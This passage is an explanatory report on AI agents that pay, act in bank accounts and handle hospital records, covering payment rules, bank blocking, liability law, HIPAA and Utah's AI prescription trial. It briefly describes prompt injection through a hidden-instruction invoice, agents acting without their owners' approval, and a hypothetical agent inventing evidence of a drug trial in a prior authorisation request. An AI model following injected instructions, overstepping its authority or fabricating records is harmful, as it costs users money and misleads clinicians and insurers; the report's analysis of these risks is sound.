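4. The merchant checks whether its visitor is an acceptable agent or an unwanted bot. The merchant's bank then sends the request through the network to the cardholder's bank, which checks the limits and approves or refuses the payment.
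5. If something goes wrong, the cardholder disputes the charge. The cardholder's bank can claim the money back from the merchant's bank, and the merchant can contest the claim with evidence, such as a delivery record.

Online shops have long tried to keep bots out, so an agent that looks like a bot may fail at the fourth step. Santander describes agents that use Mastercard's Agent Pay system as "visible" participants, and this visibility should help merchants let them in.

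The limits can control the price but not the choice of shirt, so the token will still work if the agent buys a blue one for 19 euros. The charge will also be hard to dispute, because the usual grounds are that the cardholder didn't authorise the payment, the goods never arrived or they didn't match their description. This merchant sent exactly what the agent ordered. EU buyers can usually return online purchases within 14 days, so the wrong shirt is a minor problem, but that right doesn't cover a hotel room booked for a fixed date.

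EU law also generally requires payers to confirm an online payment in a way that is tied to the exact amount and recipient. This is easier when the user approves a purchase at checkout than when the agent makes it overnight. Exceptions include payments of up to 30 euros, which could cover a T-shirt.

Robinhood offers its card for agents as a product rather than a pilot. The Decoder reports that customers can link an agent to a virtual version of their Robinhood credit card and have the agent book flights or restaurant tables. Spending limits apply, and the agent doesn't receive the real card number. An ordinary virtual card number works at any merchant that accepts cards, so the merchant may not know that an agent is paying.

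A 500-dollar spending limit won't stop an agent from booking a 400-dollar flight on the wrong day. US law caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use at 50 dollars, but the card issuer can argue that the customer authorised the agent to book flights. If a thief gets hold of a virtual card number, the customer has a much better claim and can cancel that number without replacing the main card.

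### Stablecoin payments through x402

Coinbase's x402 is a protocol that lets software pay over the web without a card or an account with the seller. Its name comes from 402, the web's long-reserved status code for "Payment Required". *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) describes agents using x402 to buy digital services with stablecoins, which are crypto tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar.

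Suppose an agent needs a weather forecast that costs one cent. It requests the forecast, and the seller's server replies with code 402, the price and a wallet address. The agent's wallet software signs the payment, and the agent repeats the request with the signed payment attached. The server checks the payment, submits it to a blockchain and returns the forecast.

This can take a few seconds. Selling a forecast for one cent by card would make little sense, because card fees often include a fixed charge larger than that. But x402 has no equivalent of the card network's dispute process. If the forecast never arrives, no bank can take the money back from the seller, and the buyer may know only the seller's wallet address. Stablecoin issuers can often freeze the tokens at an address, but they do this mainly in response to crimes and court orders, not customer complaints.

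Nobody would dispute a one-cent payment anyway, but an agent stuck in a loop could buy the forecast 50,000 times and lose 500 dollars. A prompt injection could also send it to a seller who charges 500 dollars and delivers nothing. As with the wallet thefts, the owner's main protection is a spending cap that the wallet software enforces before the payment.

Gong argues that agents need receipts, records of what the seller delivered, and a way to trace each payment back to what the user authorised. These would help a buyer prove that a seller cheated, but they wouldn't get the money back. A smart contract could hold the payment until the forecast arrives, but someone would still have to judge whether the forecast was any good, and that would cost far more than a cent.

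### How much agents actually buy

The T-shirt and the airport ride are single purchases, and most of the other figures don't measure purchases. The UK department store John Lewis has said that AI agents account for 2.5 percent of searches, up from 0.3 percent a year earlier, according to *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December commentary from RUSI, a British security think tank. But those searches may not lead to sales, and when they do, a person may complete the purchase. Stein likewise measured growth in the payment tools agents could use, not in the purchases they made.

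Anyone can count x402 payments because they are on public blockchains, but a raw count would be a poor measure of real purchases. A developer testing a new service may pay their own server thousands of times, and a seller can do the same to look popular. Someone with 10 dollars and two wallets could send one cent back and forth until the total had grown by 100,000 payments and 1,000 dollars, paying only the network's fees.

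A researcher could remove much of this by excluding test networks, wallets funded from the same source, and payments that soon return to the payer. The remaining count would still include payments by ordinary scripts.

Mastercard could produce better figures for card payments. If its system identifies agents as described, it should be able to count their payments and calculate the share that cardholders dispute. It would need to exclude purchases by its own staff and partners, which would rule out the kind of pilot it has announced so far.

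### Agents inside bank accounts

Many customers give an agent their password rather than wait for their bank to offer a restricted credential. On 22 October, Nair, Basil and colleagues reported for Reuters, in *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*, that large US banks had been blocking outside agents from operating in customer accounts and making transactions. They were following up *Scoop*, a story by Mills (2026) published that morning on the news site Axios. Mills cited unnamed sources who said that banks were detecting unauthorised agents in accounts, and that some agents appeared to act independently of their users' instructions.

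The second claim is more alarming than the evidence supports. According to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, Mills later said the agents were largely following instructions and had not hacked or emptied accounts. In one example of unapproved behaviour, an agent called a bank with a complaint without first asking the account holder. Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts* found no confirmed customer losses in either report. Mills also reports that banks struggle to tell whether a user directed an agent's action. They see the action but not the instruction, so an agent that seems to act on its own may be following a user's request to "sort out this charge".

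Several banks had already announced restrictions in the preceding days. Most of the details below come from National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*, and those on Bank of America from PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money*:

| Company | Outside agents acting in accounts | What it allows or plans |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Not allowed | Read-only data through approved connectors |
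| Citigroup | Not allowed | Limited read-only data through approved connectors |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents | Controlled connections that can't move money, in development |
| Bank of America | May not move money | Read-only data; rules on liability, in development |
| Wells Fargo | Allowed at the customer's own risk | The bank can limit or end an agent's access at any time |

Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, said that 10 to 20 times a week the company blocks an agent trying to move a client's money. He told reporters that the number was small, and it is very small for a broker with millions of clients, but it includes only the agents that Schwab detects.

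### The banks' reasons

An agent that logs in with the customer's password looks like the customer to the bank's systems. As National Law Review points out, it has all the customer's permissions and no limits of its own, and it leaves no separate record of its actions. It also undermines two-factor login, which is meant to show that the customer is present. Banks fear that criminals will steal passwords from the companies that run agents, pass off their own bots as legitimate agents or use prompt injection to redirect payments.

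Meta's recently launched assistant, Muse, is among the agents that the banks are blocking. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would let an agent announce that it is acting for a customer. This would help banks apply different rules to legitimate agents. Criminals would have no reason to make their bots announce themselves, so banks would still have to look for those bots.

Banks also have a financial reason to be concerned about agents. US checking accounts pay about 0.1 percent interest on average, while alternatives pay 3.3 to 5 percent, so a customer with 10,000 dollars in checking earns about 10 dollars a year instead of 330 to 500. Most people don't bother to move their money, but an agent could do it every night and bring back only what the customer needs for the next day's bills.

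One estimate in National Law Review puts the potential cost to banks at 47 billion dollars a year. The consultancy McKinsey had earlier estimated that banks could lose up to 170 billion dollars in profits, according to Bloomberg's *McKinsey Says Bank Profits Face Possible $170 Billion AI Hit* (2025). Both figures assume that many customers will use agents this way, but the few attempts at Schwab don't yet support that assumption.

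### Whether blocking protects the banks from competition

JPMorgan is building its own tool for moving idle cash, called Smart Cash, and Schwab is introducing an assistant called Charley, which raises the suspicion that these companies are keeping out competitors. In a partisan opinion piece, *Big Banks And The Democrats Killed Clarity*, Schachtel (2026) argues that banks want to make outside apps harder or more expensive to connect so that customers use the banks' own. His accusation is about data sharing rather than agents, but banks do have something to lose from agents too. In American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?*, the consultant Daniela Hawkins warns that customers may start opening their agent instead of their bank's app.

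The security risk of shared passwords is enough to justify blocking them, whatever else the banks gain from it. CBS News reports that David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, wants banks to support agents that users have authorised, but even he told them to approach full access with a customer's credentials "carefully".

The banks' commercial motive matters more in light of what they offer in place of outside agents. Coinbase and Robinhood confine agents to separate accounts. A bank could similarly let an agent move money only between accounts that the customer owns, up to a daily cap. This would remove most of the risk that the agent pays a stranger, although a criminal might open an account in the customer's name. Such transfers would also cost banks deposits on which they pay little interest. If JPMorgan let Smart Cash make these transfers but refused outside agents with the same limits,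 security would be a much less convincing explanation for the refusal.

Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank was working with AI providers to ensure that a person authorises any money leaving an account, according to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*. Requiring approval would probably work better for payments than it did for the programmers in Anthropic's experiment, because most people would have a few payments a week to approve rather than dozens of requests an hour. But approving the nightly movement of cash would be tedious.

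### Customers' right to their own data

US rules on access to account data are unsettled, and settling them would only partly resolve the dispute over agents. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires financial companies to give consumers their account data on request, subject to rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The Act defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative" acting for an individual, though Congress presumably meant people and companies rather than software.

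In October 2024, the CFPB issued a rule that required banks to share data, free of charge, with third parties their customers had authorised. Banking groups sued the same day, and a federal court stopped the CFPB from enforcing the rule. The first deadline, 1 April 2026, passed without effect (Cozen O'Connor, *Section 1033 Compliance Date*, 2026). In August, the CFPB sent a new proposal to the White House for review but did not make its contents public (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review*, 2026). PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reports that the CFPB is moving towards letting banks charge fees. The CFPB also has to decide who counts as a consumer's representative.

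Fees could affect agents more than they affect the budgeting apps that already use this data. If a bank charged one cent per request, an app that checked a balance once a day would cost about 30 cents a month. An agent that checked every five minutes would cost more than $86 a month.

The 2024 rule mainly covered data. It would have let an agent see that a customer had $10,000 earning almost no interest, but it would not have required the bank to let the agent log in and move the money.

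### A fraudulent payment of 500 pounds

RUSI describes a very small UK business that lets an agent pay routine invoices below 1,000 pounds. A fraudster emails an invoice containing hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent follows them. Suppose the invoice is for 500 pounds and the agent pays it by bank transfer.

UK law gives customers two ways to get the money back. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The bank can make the customer bear up to 35 pounds of the loss in some cases, or all of it if the customer acted fraudulently or was grossly negligent with the account's security details.

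A payment is authorised if the payer consented to it, and the payer can consent in advance. The bank will argue that the owner did so by giving the agent authority to pay invoices. The regulations also require the payer to consent in the form agreed with the bank, and the agent may have followed that procedure. The owner can answer that permission to pay a supplier did not cover paying a criminal. The regulations help the owner somewhat, because a bank's record that someone used the correct credentials isn't necessarily enough to prove consent.

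The outcome may depend on how the owner worded the agent's instructions. "Pay our suppliers at the bank details on file" doesn't cover a payment to new details, whereas "pay any invoice under 1,000 pounds" arguably does. The bank probably never saw the instructions, so the owner would need a reliable record of them.

The second way is for victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse individuals, charities and very small businesses for most such transfers within the UK, up to 85,000 pounds. The customer's bank may deduct up to 100 pounds, and the fraudster's bank pays half of the refund. In our case, the business would get back at least 400 pounds. If its bank deducted the full 100, each bank would pay 200.

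But the scheme applies when a fraudster manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer", and RUSI notes that the rules leave it unclear what happens when the fraudster deceives software instead. The owner could argue that the fraudster deceived the business through its agent. The bank could answer that nobody at the business believed anything false. RUSI concludes that the payment may fall outside both schemes, the other because the payment was "authorised" and this one because no human was deceived.

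This would be a strange result, because an owner who read the same false invoice and paid it by hand would probably get a refund. The bank can reasonably object that it didn't choose the agent and couldn't test it. Warnings also complicate refunds. UK banks often warn customers when the name on an account doesn't match the name they entered, and can refuse a refund if the customer ignored warnings through gross negligence. But if the agent clicked past the warning, the owner never saw it.

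The result depends heavily on how the fraudster got the money:

| How the fraudster gets the money | UK, very small business | US, consumer account |
|---|---|---|
| Deceives the owner, who makes the transfer | Refund, less up to £100 | Usually no right to a refund |
| Deceives the agent, which makes the transfer | Unclear under both schemes | Probably no refund |
| Gets the password from the agent and makes the transfer | Probably a refund, unless the owner was grossly negligent | Probably a refund, if the customer reports it promptly |
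| Runs a fake shop, where the agent pays by credit card | Good chance of a refund | Good chance of a refund |

The second and third rows are an odd pair because the worse outcome may depend on the type of account. An agent that reveals the key to a crypto wallet harms the owner more than one that makes a single bad payment, but a bank customer may be better off if the agent reveals the password than if it makes the payment, because a fraudster who uses the password clearly acts without authority.

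In the last row, the owner could use the card network's dispute process. UK credit card companies are also jointly liable with the seller for most purchases between £100 and £30,000. Fake shops are a danger for shopping agents. RUSI reports that in June the scam-checking service Ask Silver found ChatGPT recommending copies of the website of Russell & Bromley, a shoe brand whose real site had closed.

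### The same payment in the United States

US consumers have rights under Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer makes it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. But the rule excludes transfers by anyone the consumer gave access to the account, until the consumer tells the bank that this person no longer has authority. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable if, for example, a relative or co-worker with such access exceeds their instructions.

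If courts treat an agent like the co-worker, the customer bears the whole loss. Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* takes this view and calls refunds highly unlikely. The law is a little less clear, because Regulation E defines a person as a human or an organisation, and a language model is neither. A court could instead treat the model as the customer's tool, which would also leave the customer with the loss. The customer's best argument is that the fraudster used the agent to make the transfer, and that nobody had given the fraudster access. The CFPB accepts a similar argument when a fraudster tricks a customer into revealing a password and then uses it. Courts would have to extend that reasoning to a fraudster who never had the password.

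Banks have started to change their contracts to treat an agent's actions as the customer's own. Wells Fargo's terms have treated every transaction by a customer's agent as authorised since 24 November, and Chase's terms will treat an agent's instructions as the customer's from 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review. Wells Fargo's new terms apply to anyone who keeps using the service, with no signature required, according to the bank's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*.

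However, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not allow a contract to waive a consumer's rights. If a court decided that the fraudster's transfer was unauthorised, the bank could not rely on these clauses. Hill (2026) reports in *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* that lawyers expect such disputes to lead to litigation. Until then, the clauses will probably discourage most customers from pursuing a loss of a few hundred dollars.

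Regulation E does not protect business accounts, so the business in RUSI's example would be worse off in the United States. Under US commercial law, a business usually bears the loss if its bank acted in good faith and followed an agreed security procedure that was commercially reasonable.

None of these payment rules makes the agent's developer pay for the loss, although the developer can do more than the customer or the bank to make the agent resist prompt injection. PYMNTS reports that Bank of America is working with developers on liability rules. These rules could make developers cover part of the loss.

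A US customer who notices a bad payment should tell the bank at once that the agent no longer has authority, because Regulation E treats transfers the agent makes after that notice differently. Changing the password is just as important. National Law Review advises banks to have staff record the agent's name and provider during such calls, and to be ready to replace the customer's credentials on request.

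## AI agents at work on hospital and patient records

Intermountain Health, a system of 33 hospitals based in Salt Lake City, uses AI agents to recover money from insurers that refuse to pay for care. The agents compare clinical documentation with each insurer's requirements. Unlike the outside agents that banks are blocking, they belong to the organisation whose records they read. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Intermountain credits the agents with a 50 percent improvement in "post-claims denial outcomes".

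### What a 50 percent improvement could mean

A hospital sends the insurer a claim after treating a patient, and can appeal if the insurer refuses to pay. Insurers initially denied 11.65 percent of claims from US hospitals and doctors in the first eleven months of 2025, according to HFMA's *Denials Management*.

Intermountain does not appear to have published a starting point, a sample or a definition for its 50 percent, so the figure could describe very different results. Suppose insurers used to deny 1,000 of its claims a year, all of equal value, and it recovered payment on 400 of them:

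| Meaning of "50 percent improvement" | Denied | Recovered | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agents | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| 50 percent more claims recovered | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
| Half as many claims lost | 1,000 | 700 | 300 |
| Success rate up by 50 percentage points | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Half as many claims denied | 500 | 200 | 300 |

Some of the gains may also have come from a programme Intermountain already had, in which its doctors discussed denials directly with insurers and staff tracked denied claims. Intermountain projected over 35 million dollars in revenue from that programme, according to the analytics vendor Health Catalyst. A simple before-and-after comparison could wrongly attribute some of that revenue to the agents.

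Speed may explain much of the rest. In *Intermountain turns AI into a tailwind* (Becker's Hospital Review), Dan Liljenquist, Intermountain's chief strategy officer, says AI saves about 30 minutes per appeal letter by searching the records for relevant information. If a letter used to take an hour, the same staff can now write twice as many. Hospitals leave many denials unchallenged. The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that staff at Spanish Peaks, a 20-bed hospital in rural Colorado, appeal the most valuable claims first and automatically lose any they don't resubmit in time. An agent could recover money there just by meeting the deadlines, even if its arguments were no better than the staff's.

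Agents could also recover more money without making claims more accurate. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* notes that AI-written visit records can help hospitals assign billing codes that pay more. An agent might find evidence that staff had missed, or it might describe the patient as sicker than the notes support. Intermountain could answer most of these questions by randomly assigning denied claims to staff with and without the agents, then checking a sample of the letters against the records.

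It is unclear who checks the agents' work now. Liljenquist describes the agents as "drafting" letters, which suggests that an employee finishes and sends them. He also says that riskier uses of AI go to the board for approval, but not whether this one did. Intermountain planned to have its own data team check the accuracy of a different tool, which extracts data from charts for disease registries, before rolling it out more widely, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI takes on clinical data at Intermountain Health*. The same check would suit appeal letters.

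Many of Intermountain's other agents don't need medical records. One sorted over 150,000 IT support tickets in five months and saved an estimated 20,000 staff hours, or eight minutes per ticket. Another answers employees' questions about human resources. Agents in the call centre cancel and reschedule appointments for patients, but patients will usually notice a mistake in an appointment sooner than one in their chart.

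### From paperwork towards clinical work

In early 2026, other large health systems were also keeping agents away from clinical decisions. Northwestern Medicine used agents for administrative work, documentation support and coding, where it could tolerate some errors. Its vice president of information services, Eric Shelley, said that in high-stakes clinical work "we're still in the first inning". Mass General Brigham said it had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. HonorHealth in Arizona had gone a little further. Its agents followed up with patients after discharge and helped with testing before surgery, but it had not expanded them beyond the departments that tried them.

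Epic, which makes the electronic record system in many large US hospitals, has since given its agents more to do. By February, at least seven organisations were using its AI Charting tool, which drafts visit notes and recommends orders, according to TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live* (2026). According to TechTarget's *Epic doubles down on AI growth with rapid capability expansion*, Epic's billing agent, Penny, works on prior authorisations and coding, and Epic wants future versions to submit appeals independently. Epic's AI can also read a chest X-ray report, record an unexpected finding and schedule the follow-up appointment. Although scheduling is administrative, a patient may not learn about a possible tumour if the AI overlooks a finding.

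In October, Epic was exploring agents for routine visits (Diaz, 2026, *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits*). It also launched Connectors, which let its agents read from and act in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). But a product launch shows only what is available to hospitals. Epic says over 85 percent of its customers use its AI in some capacity, but that would include hospitals that only use it to summarise charts.

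A survey of 250 health security and AI officials gives a rough idea of adoption. In it, 28 percent reported agents in production and another 44 percent were piloting or testing them, according to *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026). The survey was done for Imprivata, which sells digital security, and covers administrative agents as well as clinical ones.

Epic still presents clinicians as the decision-makers. Its Ergo Visit system, unveiled in August, suggests topics for an appointment and shows how similar patients fared on different treatments, according to TechTarget's *Epic unveils AI-driven Ergo Visit at 2026 UGM* (2026). Liljenquist wants AI to go further and help adjust blood pressure medication and renew prescriptions. Utah is already testing AI for renewals.

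### A prior authorisation request, step by step

Prior authorisation is an insurer's approval before a treatment, test or drug. DIHI, Duke University's health innovation institute, calls the usual process manual and inefficient because requirements differ between insurers and doctors often don't know them. Staff typically send progress notes, scans and laboratory results without picking out the relevant parts. DIHI has built an AI tool to find and package the evidence.

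Suppose a doctor prescribes an expensive injection for arthritis, and the insurer pays for it only if three months of a cheaper drug, methotrexate, didn't help. An agent could handle the request like this:

1. It identifies the patient and the insurance plan.
2. It fetches the insurer's current criteria for the injection.
3. It searches the record for the diagnosis, earlier drugs and test results.
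4. It writes a summary, fills in the form and attaches the supporting notes.
5. An employee reviews the request and submits it, unless the hospital lets the agent submit it alone.
6. It saves a copy in the patient's record.

Each kind of error has a different chance of coming to light:

| Error | Likely result | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the record of another patient with the same name | The insurer receives a stranger's notes | The reviewer or the insurer, if they compare birth dates or member numbers |
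| It misses a letter that shows four months of methotrexate | Denial and delay | Staff or the patient, after the denial |
| It misses a note that the patient stopped methotrexate after two weeks | Approval that the criteria don't support | Probably nobody |
| It invents a three-month trial of methotrexate | Approval based on false evidence | A reviewer who looks for the original prescription |

Errors that lead to a denial come to light because someone wants the treatment, but errors that lead to an approval may go unnoticed because only the insurer has a reason to object, and it may not look closely. Stacie Sutter of the billing company Ensemble Health Partners says in TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex* that insurers use AI to approve straightforward requests and send the rest to people. She argues that the software therefore determines which requests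 risk a denial, even if a person makes the final decision. Her employer works for hospitals, so she has a reason to criticise insurers. But if she is right, an agent could write a false request and the insurer's software could approve it without anyone reading the notes.

Once the agent saves a summary with an invented entry in the record, the next doctor may believe that methotrexate failed and rule it out. The error may also come from an earlier AI tool, since KFF describes AI-written visit summaries that enter the record automatically and move between systems. An agent that quotes such a summary accurately can therefore repeat an error it didn't make.

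Software outside the model could catch some of these errors. It could require every statement to link to a dated note, confirm that any quoted words appear in that note, and check that each attachment has the right patient number. It couldn't easily detect omissions, so staff would also need to search a random sample of records themselves. An employee who reviews every request may grow tired of doing so, as Anthropic's testers did.

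DIHI is evaluating its tool in live use, which is better than a test on old records. Its measures include the time per request, the rate of denials, the turnaround for appeals and the effect on patient care. An agent that invented evidence could improve the first three. A low denial rate is also weak evidence of accuracy because insurers approve most requests anyway. Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans for older Americans, approved 93 percent from 2019 to 2023, according to Stanford researchers quoted in Colorado Politics' *Healthcare Freefall* (2026). Epic says its agent cut the time to submit medication requests by 42 percent at Summit Health in New Jersey, but that figure doesn't measure how many requests were correct.

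### What studies have measured

A November review by Ardic (2026) finds that the evidence on clinical agents still consists largely of technical tests, prototypes and conceptual frameworks, and that relatively few studies are prospective evaluations in routine care. A prospective study would define what counts as an error before it starts, then count errors as the agent works on real patients' records.

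One of the better peer-reviewed tests, *MedAgentBench* (NEJM AI, 2025), used a simulated record system. Stanford researchers gave models 300 physician-written tasks involving 100 patient profiles. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed about 70 percent of them. It succeeded on 85 percent of the tasks that only required finding information, but on 54 percent of those that required an action, such as ordering a test. That model dates from 2024, and current ones would probably do much better, but the gap is still a reason to test finding information and taking actions separately.

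Measuring rare errors takes a fairly large trial. If an agent invents evidence in one request out of 500, a trial of 100 requests has an 82 percent chance of containing no invented evidence (0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). A hospital would need about 1,500 requests without such an error to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 500. A large health system could collect that many fairly quickly, but someone would have to check each one against the full record.

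### What HIPAA requires

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, covers insurers, most hospitals and doctors, and the suppliers that handle records for them. It has no separate rules for AI agents, so a hospital must apply the ordinary rules to an agent's access.

Hospitals must make reasonable efforts to limit the information they use or disclose to the minimum necessary for the purpose. The limit doesn't apply when a hospital sends records to a doctor for treatment, but it does apply to payment, which includes prior authorisation. An agent that requests approval for a knee scan therefore shouldn't send the patient's psychiatric notes. Because the limit also covers use, an agent that reads more than it needs can break the rule even if nothing leaves the hospital.

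*Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026), a preprint that tests safeguards on software that writes medical reports, states that agents often have more access than ordinary users because developers want to improve the agents' scope and accuracy. Narrower access has a drawback, since an agent that can search only rheumatology notes may miss a letter about methotrexate filed elsewhere. The hospital could let the agent search a somewhat wider set of records than it is allowed to send, and have separate software check what goes to the insurer.

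A supplier that handles patient data for a hospital is a "business associate". It must sign a contract that restricts what it does with the data and requires it to report breaches. Its subcontractors need similar contracts. If a billing company's agent sends notes to another company's model, a contract normally has to cover the model's provider too.

HIPAA also requires hospitals to give each user a unique identity and to record activity in systems that hold patient data. If an agent uses a doctor's login, the record shows its actions as the doctor's, just as a bank can't tell an agent with a customer's password from the customer. Even when the agent has its own login, snooping is harder to spot, because a billing agent may routinely open 3,000 charts in a day, a number that would stand out for a nurse.

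If patient information reaches the wrong person, the hospital must presume a breach unless it can show a low probability that the data was compromised. It must tell affected patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. If an agent sends the wrong patient's notes to an insurer, the hospital can argue that the risk is low because the insurer must also follow HIPAA. A low risk is harder to argue if the notes went to an unknown email address.

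The EU's General Data Protection Regulation has similar requirements on data minimisation and supplier contracts, but it applies to almost any organisation that handles health data. The organisation usually has 72 hours to report a breach to the regulator, and must tell patients if the risk to them is high. The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in medical devices that need outside assessment, but these probably don't apply to an agent that only drafts paperwork.

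### When patients bring their own agents

Patients can also give their records to an AI service of their choice. OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare and Microsoft's Copilot Health all launched in early 2026, and most such chatbots are not HIPAA-compliant, according to TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients* (2026). This isn't necessarily a violation, because HIPAA generally stops protecting the copy once it reaches a company that works for the patient rather than the hospital. The company's privacy terms then matter much more, as do state laws and the Federal Trade Commission's rules, which require many health apps to report breaches.

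The minimum necessary rule doesn't protect these patients either. Someone who wants help with one blood test may upload 20 years of notes, including details about relatives. But people have a right to their records, and an agent that explains a diagnosis or finds grounds for an appeal could be very useful to them.

Epic's alternative, Emmie, runs inside the hospital's patient portal and reads only what the patient can already see there, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Community Health Network launches Epic’s Emmie in MyChart*. Patients at Ochsner Health in New Orleans have used Emmie to reschedule more than 14,900 appointments, which saved staff nearly 750 hours, or about three minutes per appointment.

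Hospitals have less freedom than banks to refuse outside software. They generally can't withhold records from an app a patient has chosen just because they distrust it. But patients' right to a copy of their records doesn't entitle them to have an agent book appointments. In *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026), Emory Healthcare's chief AI officer, Nabile Safdar, says health systems must either block patients' agents or build their own.

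Epic may offer a third option. Deans (2026) reports in *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* that the company plans to connect outside agents to its system in 2027, but that it is still unclear which tasks the agents may perform, who controls their access and who pays for the traffic. A hospital could start by letting a patient's agent propose an appointment that the patient confirms in the portal.

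### Agents that nobody approved

In the Imprivata survey, 72 percent of respondents said that AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal approval from the IT department. The question also covers tools that aren't agents, so a doctor who pastes a letter into a chatbot could account for a "yes". The figure therefore doesn't show how many hospitals have unapproved agents working on patient records. Imprivata also benefits if hospitals worry about unapproved AI.

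In 2024, a meeting agent from the company Otter joined a call of hospital physicians in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. The leak did not require access to the record system, so limits on logins there would not have stopped it. The hospital could have prevented it by removing former staff from the invitation and blocking unknown participants.

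Imprivata's chief medical officer, Sean Kelly, recommends credentials that let an agent do only one task for a limited time. Such credentials would help with agents the hospital knows about, such as one that needs a single patient's notes for ten minutes to write an appeal. Bettelheim also cites an OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government network that held Medicare data, but that agent was not working for a hospital.

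### The breach that an agent probably did not cause

The mass exposure of patient records that Stein attributes to working AI agents probably had a different cause. Stein relies on *Are we sleepwalking into an agentic AI crisis?* (Damle, 2025), a guest article in a banking magazine. Damle writes that a "semi-autonomous AI agent" exposed more than 483,000 records by pushing confidential data into unsecured workflows. Damle names neither the company nor a source, but the number and the year match a breach at Serviceaide, an IT supplier to Catholic Health, a hospital network in western New York.

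According to Serviceaide's *Notice of Security Incident* (2025), a database of Catholic Health information was "inadvertently made publicly available" from 19 September to 5 November 2024. The notice does not mention an agent. Serviceaide found no evidence that anyone had copied the data, but could not rule it out.

The confusion over whether an AI agent caused the Serviceaide breach probably arose because the company sells agentic AI software. An early report in Becker's Hospital Review was headlined *Agentic AI data breach exposes 483,000 New York health system patients*, but its text described an exposed database. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1070*, an automated classifier lists AI as the main cause, while the description gives the cause as a misconfigured database. By December, Damle was saying that an agent had moved the data itself.

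An agent could in principle have changed the database's settings, but nobody has offered evidence that one did. Companies were also leaving patient data open on the web well before they had AI agents. BankInfoSecurity's *Agentic AI Tech Firm Says Health Data Leak Affects 483,000* (2025) describes a similar exposure in 2019 at Inmediata, a company that processes medical claims. So the breach should not count as evidence of how often agents leak records, though Stein's figures on tools don't depend on it.

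Patients can wait months to learn of a leak. Serviceaide discovered the exposure on 15 November 2024, but its letter to patients is dated 9 May 2025, 175 days later. HIPAA gives a supplier up to 60 days to tell the hospital and the hospital up to 60 days to tell patients, which allows at most 120 days even if the two periods run one after the other. Serviceaide spent much of the time working out whose data the database contained, but the notice still looks late because regulators generally count from the discovery of an incident.

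Serviceaide offered the affected patients a year of credit monitoring, and a former patient sued the company that May, according to *AI company sued over breach affecting New York health system patients* in Becker's Hospital Review. Inmediata's settlements with regulators, states and patients totaled about $2.75 million for 1.6 million people, or roughly $1.70 each. At that rate, Serviceaide would pay about $830,000.

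## Utah's trial of prescription renewal by AI

Utah has agreed to let an AI system renew some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one, which goes well beyond the administrative work that most hospitals give their agents. The system comes from Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors. In October 2026, nine months after the state announced the trial, doctors were still approving every renewal, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

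### Relief from the rules in return for reports

US law generally lets only licensed professionals prescribe. In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can arrange for a regulator to relax its rules for one company for a limited time. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, it needs the consent of the agency that regulates the industry, in this case the Division of Professional Licensing.

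Although the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is titled a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025, and the state announced it the following January. In the agreement, the division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice while the company keeps to the terms, but it doesn't give the AI a licence. The division makes a similar promise to any Doctronic doctor who is only the named prescriber on an AI renewal and has no direct contact with the patient. Once doctors stop reviewing every case, a prescription could therefore carry the name of a doctor who never looked at it.

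In return, Doctronic must report every month how many requests its AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and what users complained about. It must also report any harm it learns of. Other laws still apply, and patients keep their right to sue. Either the office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time. The 12-month term was due to end around 24 October 2026 unless the state extended it by up to a year. The state does not appear to have announced an extension.

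### Which drugs the AI may renew

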